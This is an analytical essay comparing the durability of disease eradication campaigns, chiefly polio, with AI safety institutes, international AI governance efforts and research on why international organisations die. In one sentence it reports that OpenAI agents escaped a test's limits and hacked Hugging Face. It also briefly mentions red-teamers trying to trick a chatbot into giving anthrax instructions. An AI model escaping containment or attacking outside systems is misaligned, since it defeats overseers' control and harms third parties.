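| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 56 | 84 | 140 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 so far | 42 by 23 October | 11 by 30 November | at least 53 |

The low numbers of 2021–2023 encouraged people to think the programme had almost won. Molodecky and Sutter later found that immunity to type 1 had fallen below 90 per cent in both countries during those years, because the pandemic had interrupted vaccination. Type 2 outbreaks also stopped, even though immunity was below 80 per cent. They attribute the low numbers to lockdowns, which kept people from carrying the virus between cities. In Afghanistan, the end of the war and the campaign of November 2021 probably also helped. Managers had taken credit for a fall they had not fully explained, and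 the virus returned when people started travelling again.

The 2025 total also took a long time to become clear. Pakistan's border with Afghanistan closed on 12 October 2025, and Afghan samples could not reach the regional laboratory in Islamabad, according to WHO's *Statement of the forty fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Afghanistan had opened its own polio laboratory in February 2024, but it was still not working in mid-2025. In late December, ReliefWeb posted a count of nine Afghan cases for the year. The count is now 21, and most of the increase probably came from the backlog of samples.

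By July 2026, Pakistan had recorded only three polio cases that year, and WHO spoke of a historic opportunity to end polio there (Ahmed, 2026, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*). By the end of November it had recorded 11, nine of them in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Khan, 2026, *11th polio case of 2026 reported from K-P's Khyber district*).

Afghanistan's rise is much steeper. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases by 23 October, twice the total for all of 2025. Afghan officials mainly blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Returning families may well have carried the virus, but that does not explain why it spreads so easily once it arrives. Six of seven cases announced in September were in Kandahar and Helmand, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026). Both are among the southern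 provinces where the authorities had refused house-to-house vaccination.

### The United States leaves WHO

The first Trump administration gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave WHO. Withdrawal takes a year, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered the withdrawal again on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This time no presidential election fell within the notice period, and the United States left in January 2026.

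When the United States left WHO, the organisation lost its largest donor and the American experts who had worked inside it. The US administration also closed USAID's operations in July 2025 and ended more than 80 per cent of its programmes. The United States had given over $4.8 billion to polio eradication since the campaign began. The president's budget proposal would also have ended CDC's polio funding of close to $200 million a year. Leaving WHO did not by itself oblige the United States to leave GPEI, since CDC is a partner in its own right, but CDC and WHO could no longer work together as closely.

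American policy was one cause of the shortage, but Germany and Britain had also reduced their support, according to Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%*. Levin (2026), in *World Polio Day*, describes a British decision to end direct funding for GPEI. The Oversight Board approved a 2026 budget of $786 million, after a 30 per cent cut, and GPEI (2025) put its funding gap up to 2029 at $1.7 billion. In December 2025 donors in Abu Dhabi pledged about $1.9 billion, most of it from the Gates Foundation. The pledges kept the programme going but made it more dependent on one private donor.

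### What to keep when the money falls

GPEI is protecting work in the places with the most polio and cutting support to lower-risk countries, which makes sense if the aim is to stop transmission soon. However, polio workers in those countries also look for measles, help with other vaccines and respond to epidemics. In 2014, Nigeria used staff and methods from its polio programme to stop an Ebola outbreak in Lagos.

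GPEI has known about this problem for years. In 2016 it created a second monitoring board under Donaldson, the Transition Independent Monitoring Board, to follow the handover of polio staff and systems to national health services. The board's 2025 report, *The lost art of future-proofing*, is subtitled "Polio transition's continuing struggles".

Governments would like to keep the laboratories and surveillance, but many can't pay for them. They also disagree with GPEI about staff. Afghanistan's polio director complained that an international employee cost $10,000–20,000 a month and an Afghan about $3,000. He wanted more Afghans hired, who would know the country better. But Afghan staff might find it harder to refuse an order from the Taliban.

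Nigeria is a warning against cutting too early. After its last wild case in 2016, the preventive campaigns that had kept its teams in practice ended. Molodecky and Sutter think this weakened its response to type 2 outbreaks. One strain that emerged there in 2020 caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries. Pakistan and Afghanistan, which still had experienced teams because they still had wild polio, stopped their type 2 outbreaks.

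### Control instead of eradication

In 2006 two leaders of the smallpox campaign, Isao Arita and Frank Fenner, argued in *Science* with Miyuki Nakane that polio eradication was unrealistic. Arita had run WHO's smallpox unit after Henderson, and Fenner had chaired the Global Commission. The three proposed holding polio below about 500 cases a year through good routine vaccination. They pointed out that polio was much harder to detect than smallpox and that the oral vaccine could itself start outbreaks.

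Their case has grown stronger in some ways since then. Wild polio has stayed below 500 cases a year since 2012, yet the campaign still costs hundreds of millions of dollars annually. Parents who are repeatedly offered polio drops, but not clean water or treatment for diarrhoea, may reasonably wonder whose priorities these are. Eradicating polio would also save less than eradicating smallpox did, because countries expect to keep giving the injected vaccine for at least ten years after they stop using the oral one.

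Supporters of eradication reply that polio would not stay at 50 cases a year if the campaign relaxed. One hidden infection can start an outbreak where immunity has fallen, as Nigeria's boycott and the type 2 switch both showed. Barrett argued of eradication in general that holding a disease just above zero costs nearly as much as finishing. Poor countries would also have to accept some paralysis from the oral vaccine for as long as they used it. Vaccine-derived type 2 alone caused more than 500 cases a year from 2020 to 2022, exceeding the limit Arita and Fenner had suggested.

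The reply is a convincing argument against a sudden retreat, but a weaker one against a slower campaign that puts more money into clinics, sanitation and routine vaccines. Such a campaign could improve children's health even if eradication took another 15 years. It would work only if donors moved their polio money into those services, and recent cuts suggest that many would keep it. In June 2025 the United States said it would stop funding Gavi too. A change of goal also wouldn't solve the problem in southern Afghanistan, because controlling polio, like eradicating it, depends on finding the 20–30 per cent of children whom vaccinators now miss.

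## AI safety bodies since 2023 and the governments that changed around them

Governments have had dedicated AI safety bodies for three years, while the polio campaign has run for 38. The leaders who created the first two have both already left office. The tests that yaws control failed also apply to these bodies: whether the work continued, whether its purpose stayed the same, and whether outsiders could check the result.

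In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. That week Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The institutes were to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to develop better tests, but they had no power to make companies cooperate.

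### Britain: one institute, three prime ministers

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Labour later changed leaders, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026.

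The institute kept testing AI models throughout. In April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Non-profit groups in other countries have adopted its testing tools.

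Some of the people stayed too. Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister when Burnham took office, although the post moved to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, is now one of the institute's two directors.

The institute's purpose narrowed in 2025, but it still covered the severe harms that the Bletchley declaration focused on. The change hurt people who suffer from biased AI systems more than people worried about catastrophe.

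The institute does worst on the third test. In 2024 Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). The government has not delivered it, so the institute still sees new models only because companies choose to share them. In November 2026 Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules in *Guardrails for growth*, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

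The institute has survived an election and a change of prime minister, but a few companies could stop much of its work by withholding their next models. It therefore has to stay on good terms with them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes this as a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

### The United States: a new name and new tasks

The American institute began under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a much older agency in the Commerce Department. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, less than a tenth of what the British taskforce had started with. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

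Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The director of the US AI Safety Institute left the next month, and its staff expected layoffs. The policy writer Anton Leicht recalls in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the government almost closed the institute by accident.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but he also told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

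The American institute probably survived because it was part of NIST. The executive order was revoked in a day, but the staff and the agreements with companies belonged to an agency that no president had a reason to abolish. The American institute's purpose changed more than the British one's did. Its staff must now look for dangers in American models while defending the companies that make them against foreign rules, and those two tasks could conflict if the staff find a serious danger.

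### The network drops the word "safety"

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump's election. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model from Meta to see how differences in method affected their results.

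South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, less than a week before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament overturned the declaration within hours, Yoon lost office, and the opposition won the presidency in June 2025. This was the closest thing to a coup that any of these institutes has faced, although the civilian state kept working throughout. The network met in Seoul in July 2026, with South Korea still a member.

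In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name.

| Body | First name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |
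| Summits | AI Safety Summit (2023) | AI Action Summit (2025), AI Impact Summit (2026) |

In the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), British officials attributed the network's new name to its "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. They did not mention American politics, but the two institutes that had started the movement had already dropped "safety" from their names, and Trump's officials disliked the word.

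On a favourable reading, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name so that its work could continue. All ten stayed, including the United States, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first joint guidance on testing AI models seven months later. The guidance covers practical matters such as choosing tests, finding out the most a model can do, and making results from different laboratories comparable. It builds on a NIST document, so the network was still using American technical work under Trump. Severe harms were also still under discussion. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon.

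The less favourable reading is that the network's purpose changed. The press release mentions trust, AI adoption, growth and jobs, but not preventing catastrophe. Measurement is useful for safety, but companies can also use it to sell products. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision a test will inform. That question is awkward for the network because no member has promised to act if a test shows that a model is dangerous.

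Both readings are partly right. The renaming preserved the technical work and probably kept the United States in the network, but it also made it easier to continue the work without acting on the results. The network has not lost its purpose as completely as yaws control did after 1964, because several members still do their own testing for the most serious dangers.

### Summits, an expert report and a UN panel

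Three other efforts have tried to keep governments talking about AI risks or to give them a shared view of the science. Each depends on different people for its money and members.

| | AI summits | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each host government | Mainly Britain | The UN, with voluntary contributions |
| Who appoints | The host chooses the theme and guests | Britain chose the chair; about 30 countries nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
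| If one state leaves | The next host carries on, perhaps with another agenda | It survives unless that state is Britain | It continues, but may lose money |

The summits were the easiest to start and to redirect. France hosted the third, in February 2025, and gave much more attention to investment and public benefits than to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. India's summit, in February 2026, had a still broader theme. The series survived largely because later hosts gave up its original purpose. Leicht argues that the British plan for a permanent series on safety failed because other participants started to care about AI and no longer accepted Britain's agenda.

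The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and has kept its purpose better. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a large group of researchers who summarise the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. The United States did not back the second edition, but Bengio's group published it in February 2026. Continuing without British support would be much harder, because the report's secretariat is inside the UK's AI Security Institute.

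The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so a government can't recall a scientist whose findings it dislikes. The Assembly approved the first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, and the panel went ahead even though the United States voted against.

That makes the panel the hardest of the three for one election to stop. But it covers only non-military AI, and it cannot test a company's unreleased models. The AI Security Institute can test them, but a single government could close it much more easily. So far, bodies with broader political support have had less access to the technology.

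### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries but no joint AI safety institute. US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

China and the United States resumed talks on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News (2026).

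Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November".

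Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the U.S.-China channel. In mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).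 The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue. If the leaders' conversation was the exchange, it took place on the planned date. But neither account suggests that officials compared testing methods, which would have been the more useful part.

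The dialogue has already survived some hostility. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. US-Soviet cooperation on smallpox also survived hostility, but it went through WHO, which had its own staff and budget. The AI dialogue is attached to trade talks, depends on two politicians, and has no office of its own to keep it going if the tariff truce collapses or Bessent leaves.

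The incident channel also relies on each government to report its own problems. Somalia, Iran and Iraq all hid smallpox outbreaks, and a government whose AI system had caused an accident could have stronger reasons to hide it.

### The Manchester Compact and the letter of 29 November

Britain has proposed something wider. On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

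- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI. The latest budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, though the announcement does not give the institute's share.

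On the same day, the institute published a four-page letter to Burnham, dated 29 November and signed by its directors. They warned that no known method ensures that AI models act as intended (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

The letter makes the compact's first aim look very ambitious. Governments can require a company to report incidents or admit inspectors, and check whether it has, but they cannot make AI reliably do what people want if nobody knows how. The malaria campaign made a similar mistake in 1955, when it promised eradication without knowing how to stop transmission in tropical Africa. The second half of the compact's first aim, noticing problems and stepping in, is more realistic for now.

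Publishing the letter was good for openness, but it is weak evidence that the institute is independent, because Burnham had asked for it to be published and it supported the policy he was announcing. Unlike the polio campaign's monitoring board, the institute is part of a government department, and nobody yet knows whether it could publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister.

The compact's biggest political problem is the United States. Trump said at Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China is more open to global rules, but says the UN should be the main channel for them (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Britain could weaken the compact until Trump accepts it, or adopt a stronger one with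 fewer countries and hope a later American government joins.

The G20 chair also changes every year. South Korea is due to take over in 2028, which may help because it hosted the second AI summit and has its own AI safety institute. But the Bletchley summits changed direction as soon as a host had other priorities. The compact would need permanent staff or regular reporting to avoid the same result.

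### Can governments agree before a crisis?

Leicht doubts that governments can agree on AI rules before very powerful systems arrive. Leicht thinks the United States wants little from other countries on AI, and that neither it nor China will accept inspections that expose valuable secrets. Governments also disagree about how important AI will become. Each time a government takes AI more seriously, its priorities change and earlier compromises lose their value. Leicht therefore expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry after something has gone wrong.

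Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) that rapid global progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when doing nothing has become too damaging.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary science committee, asked whether voluntary promises from companies were still enough. The US–China agreement came in September, after weeks of calls for tighter regulation. Much as Leicht would have predicted, it was narrow, it grew out of trade talks, and leaders announced it at a summit.

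But Leicht was too dismissive in arguing that smaller countries know less about AI than the United States and China do and have no technical advantage to bargain with. Ministers said many governments wanted to learn from the British institute after it tested Claude Mythos. Sunak's government created the institute before any crisis, and the institute's staff could brief Burnham in 2026 because they had spent three years testing models. Ethiopia's smallpox programme also depended on people in place before the 1974 revolution.

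A deal made in a crisis may not last either. Leicht's best example of a successful one is the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States left in 2018 after a new president took office.

### Seven changes of leader

Countries that already had an AI institute have changed national leader at least seven times: twice each in Britain and Japan, and once each in the United States, Canada and South Korea. All five institutes still exist, though not all under their original names.

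This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the next 30 years. If each change of leader brought a 10 per cent chance that the institute would close, there would still be a 48 per cent chance that all five survived seven changes between them, so the record is compatible with that risk. At the same risk, an institute that faced eight changes over 30 years would have only a 43 per cent chance of surviving them all.

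The institutes have also had favourable conditions. AI became more powerful and prominent in these years, which gave new leaders a reason to keep people who understood it. The eradication campaigns, by contrast, often lost donors' support when their diseases became rare. No AI institute has yet been through a long period without alarming events while ministers wanted to save money. None has worked through a civil war, and the network has never had to replace a member that paid for most of its work.

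No government has had to make a large sacrifice because of an institute's findings. Keeping a testing office open costs a rich country very little, while delaying a profitable model as a rival goes ahead would cost far more. Three years of meetings and joint guidance are not evidence that governments would agree to such a delay.

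## What the programmes that lasted have in common

AI safety bodies have a record of only three years, which is too short to show what keeps them going. The seven disease campaigns have run long enough to compare, although only two of them ended in eradication.

| | Yaws, 1952–64 | Malaria, 1955–69 | Smallpox, 1959–80 | Rinderpest, 1962–2011 | Screwworm, 1972 to now | Guinea worm, 1986 to now | Polio, 1988 to now |
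|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host organisation | WHO and UNICEF, then local clinics | WHO, advising national programmes | WHO's smallpox unit | IBAR, FAO and charities | US commissions with Mexico, then Panama | Carter Center | Partnership of six |
| Main funders | WHO and UNICEF | United States | WHO, United States, Soviet Union, Sweden | Europe and African governments | United States | Foundations, companies, governments | Gates Foundation, Rotary, governments |
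| Main tool | Penicillin | DDT | Vaccine | Vaccine | Sterile flies | Filters and larvicide | Oral vaccine |
| End point | No transmission, later just treatment | No transmission | No human cases | No circulating virus | None: a permanent barrier | No infections in people or animals | No wild or vaccine-derived virus |
| Order of work | Mass treatment, then clinics | Spray, search, hand over | Mass vaccination, then containment | Mass vaccination, then remaining pockets | Southwards to Panama | All countries, war zones finishing late | All countries; type 2 vaccine withdrawn first |
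| Put off | Last 5 per cent of cases | Tropical Africa | Full programme in Ethiopia; destroying the virus | Proof of freedom until vaccination stopped | South America | Little on purpose | Withdrawing vaccine types 1 and 3 |
| Independent check | None | WHO certification | International commissions | WOAH reviews, expert committee | Commission's own inspections | WHO certification | Regional commissions, monitoring board |
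| Worst disruption | Merger into weak clinics | Loss of US money for WHO | Bangladesh war, 1971 | End of joint rounds, 1976 | Breach in Panama, 2022–23 | Civil war in Sudan | Afghan bans; 2016 vaccine switch |
| Outcome | Returned | Gone from many countries, back in others | Eradicated | Eradicated | Back in the United States in 2026 | 10 human cases in 2025 | At least 53 wild cases in 2026 |

How long a programme lasts does not determine whether it succeeds. The polio programme has run for 38 years without eradicating the disease, while the malaria campaign permanently eliminated malaria from many countries in 14 years.

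### Six possible explanations

A narrow goal seems to help a programme last only when staff are free to change how they pursue it. Smallpox staff had one disease to end and could count the cases, so a new minister could probably see at once what the programme was for. The malaria campaign had an equally narrow goal but relied on one insecticide. Rinderpest vaccinators in southern Sudan, by contrast, kept herders' support by treating other cattle diseases too.

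Local staff can often keep working through a revolution, but an ordinary reorganisation can remove them. They kept several programmes running when foreigners had to leave. Tadesse Fissehaye could negotiate with armed groups in Eritrea, and Bangladeshi teams worked through two coups. But Sri Lanka's government disbanded its own malaria teams, even though they were highly skilled, and Bangladesh pulled its health workers out of the field for training in 1973, in the middle of an epidemic.

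Dealing with whoever holds the territory matters only where there is a war or a divided country, so it can't explain what happened in Sri Lanka. The best example is rinderpest in Sudan, where vaccinators worked with both sides and the last outbreak came seven years before the peace agreement. Polio in Afghanistan is the exception. GPEI has dealt with the Taliban both as insurgents and as a government, yet reported cases have doubled this year. Talks give a team access only on terms that the people in control will accept.

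Visible progress helps with fundraising until case numbers get very low, when it becomes a reason to spend the money on something else. The Guinea worm newsletter gives donors and ministers a monthly count of cases, and the campaign has kept its supporters for 40 years. But Sri Lanka stopped spraying after a year with 17 malaria cases, and the yaws programme wound down after cases fell by 95 per cent.

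The malaria campaign, which relied heavily on American money, is the usual warning against having one main donor. The polio programme has more funders and continued on a smaller budget after the United States, Germany and Britain all reduced their support. Smallpox fits this pattern less well, because its many potential donors gave very little for years. The screwworm barrier doesn't fit it either, since one government paid most of the bill and kept paying.

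Independent checks help people decide whether to believe a result and can expose problems early, but somebody else has to act on the findings. They helped the smallpox campaign a great deal, because countries could stop vaccinating once sceptical outsiders had agreed that the disease was gone. But the polio programme has the most critical monitoring board of any campaign and has still missed its goals, and smallpox stayed out of South America even though the inspection there was superficial.

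### What the failures share

The failures have more in common than the successes do. The yaws programme, Sri Lanka's malaria programme, Joint Programme 15 and the polio vaccine switch all removed a protection before anyone had shown that the remaining staff could detect and stop a return of the disease. The second rinderpest campaign, which succeeded, required countries to pass tests in stages.

Even this pattern has exceptions. Smallpox surveillance in western Africa declined after 1972, but the disease did not return because the virus had already gone. The screwworm barrier failed even though its staff, factory and inspections were all in place. Still, the pattern fits more of the cases in the table than any of the six explanations above.

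### How far seven campaigns can take the argument

If each of the six features is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and seven campaigns can cover at most seven of them. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

Biology is a serious alternative to all of these explanations. Smallpox and rinderpest each had an effective vaccine, survivors were immune, and neither virus could persist in survivors or circulate indefinitely in another species. None of the other five targets had all of these advantages, so someone could have picked out the two successes from biology alone, without knowing how the campaigns were managed.

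Comparing efforts against the same disease partly avoids this problem, because the biology stays much the same. The rinderpest virus was no easier to fight in the second campaign than in Joint Programme 15, but better methods ended it. Sri Lanka cut spraying in 1954 and again in 1964, and the results differed greatly, depending largely on whether the teams were still in place to resume it. Both comparisons are better evidence than the contrast between smallpox and malaria.

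The records are uneven too. The smallpox campaign has a detailed official history, while for yaws even basic reporting lapsed in some countries. The yaws programme may have had good local staff or clever managers whose work went largely unrecorded. The table also omits hookworm and yellow fever, two early targets that nobody eradicated.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) makes a similar complaint about political science. Scholars have written at length about why NATO survived the Cold War, but have seldom compared it with alliances that dissolved. Unless they also study the organisations that died, they can't tell whether those had the same features as the survivors.

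### Why international organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied both surviving and dead organisations, 561 in all, founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had died, at an average age of 23. About half of these deaths came within 20 years of founding.

Successors took over some or all of the work of 61 of the organisations that died, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. Excluding these organisations, the death rate is about 21 per cent. States formally dissolved 58 organisations, while 48 gradually became inactive and stayed so for ten years.

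Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazard model to estimate how much each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of dying at any given age, holding the other features constant. Technical and scientific bodies had about a 40 per cent lower risk than economic ones. Each extra member state was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, but size may be partly a result of success, because successful organisations attract members.

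Of 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began in 1914, 16 had disappeared by the late 1920s. These included two of the 19 technical bodies and six of the ten economic ones. The organisations that lasted had an average of 14 members at the start of the war, compared with seven for those that disappeared. Two commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube lasted even though their members had fought each other. The Danube commission collected fees from ships, so finance ministries could not cut its income.

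The technical finding fits smallpox, where the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate without discussing their own security. The evidence on narrow goals is inconsistent. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that narrowly focused organisations are more likely to die, but her model gives them a lower estimated risk than broad ones, and the difference could be chance. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite her later study as linking broad mandates to a higher risk. That study, *What kills international organisations?*, found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death.

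A large staff also seems to help. The Loop's *Trump’s ‘America First’ approach has targeted international institutions* reports that in a sample of 150 organisations, only four with large bureaucracies have dissolved since 1815, all after major political shocks. But size does not guarantee survival. *The Death of Major International Organizations* lists 21 major bodies that died in the same period.

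All these studies count organisations, but most of the campaigns were programmes within an organisation. WHO is large, technical and nearly global, so it should be likely to survive, and it did outlive its malaria campaign. The Carter Center and the polio partnership don't meet Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's definition. The numbers are therefore more useful for choosing a host organisation than for keeping a particular programme running within it.

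### Organisations that meet but do little

An organisation can also survive without doing its job. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) rated 70 international economic organisations year by year between 1948 and 2013. An organisation was "alive" if it met at least once that year and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict. It was a "zombie" if it still operated but trade fell short of that level, and "dead" if it was inactive. About 52 per cent of the sample were alive, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead.

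Trade is a crude test, because members may trade little for reasons no secretariat can change. But Gray's explanation is relevant to eradication programmes. Organisations were more often alive when their officials could make decisions without constant approval from governments, and when their headquarters were in a city where good people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department offers its staff for living there. The secretariat of the Caribbean Community is in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when governments chose it. Crime and poverty later made senior posts hard to fill.

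This suggests that it is important for a host to be able to keep good staff and let them act, as the Carter Center did with Emmanuel Miri in Nigeria and WHO did with its smallpox staff in Bangladesh.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that a dormant organisation can cheaply preserve its legal authority, contacts and institutional memory until governments want it again. The body that administered Marshall Plan aid in Europe had little to do by the late 1950s, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group, met in full in 2012 for the first time in 18 years. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organisations that have been inactive for ten years stay inactive.

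Among the campaigns, IBAR is the nearest equivalent. It still existed when rinderpest returned and could ask Europe to pay for a second campaign. But a legal mandate lasts much longer than practical skill. The United States lost nearly all its overseas malaria specialists within ten years, and the Chiapas fly factory had closed long before screwworm spread north again.

### New leaders and old commitments

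A change of government disturbs foreign policy more when the new leader relies on different social groups from the previous one. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) describes a study by Mattes and Ashley Leeds of every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. They found this pattern in military alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade, although for sanctions it held only when they left out the United States.

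Democracies were at least as steady as other states, except on trade. Mattes's explanation is that democratic leaders need a large coalition, which is likely to overlap with their predecessor's, and that legislatures, courts and officials can slow a change down. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, judges ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) similarly found that a change of leader made a dispute at the World Trade Organization much more likely in autocracies, but not in democracies.

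The campaigns fit this only loosely. Nobody prevented Zanzibar's leader from stopping malaria spraying, but Ethiopia's new military rulers supported smallpox eradication more than the emperor had. Few governments win or lose power over smallpox, so a new regime may have little reason to reverse its predecessor's policy. Mattes also warns that political polarisation could make democracies less steady, especially if leaders start undoing the other side's work for its own sake.

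### When a country walks out

Governments often threaten to leave international organisations, but by some counts they carry out only about one in ten of these threats. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 387 withdrawals worldwide between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Countries were more likely to leave when their views had moved away from those of other members or their power was declining. Nationalist or populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave.

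About half of the countries that left international organisations later rejoined, sometimes after many years. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. The Soviet Union's return to WHO was decisive for smallpox eradication.

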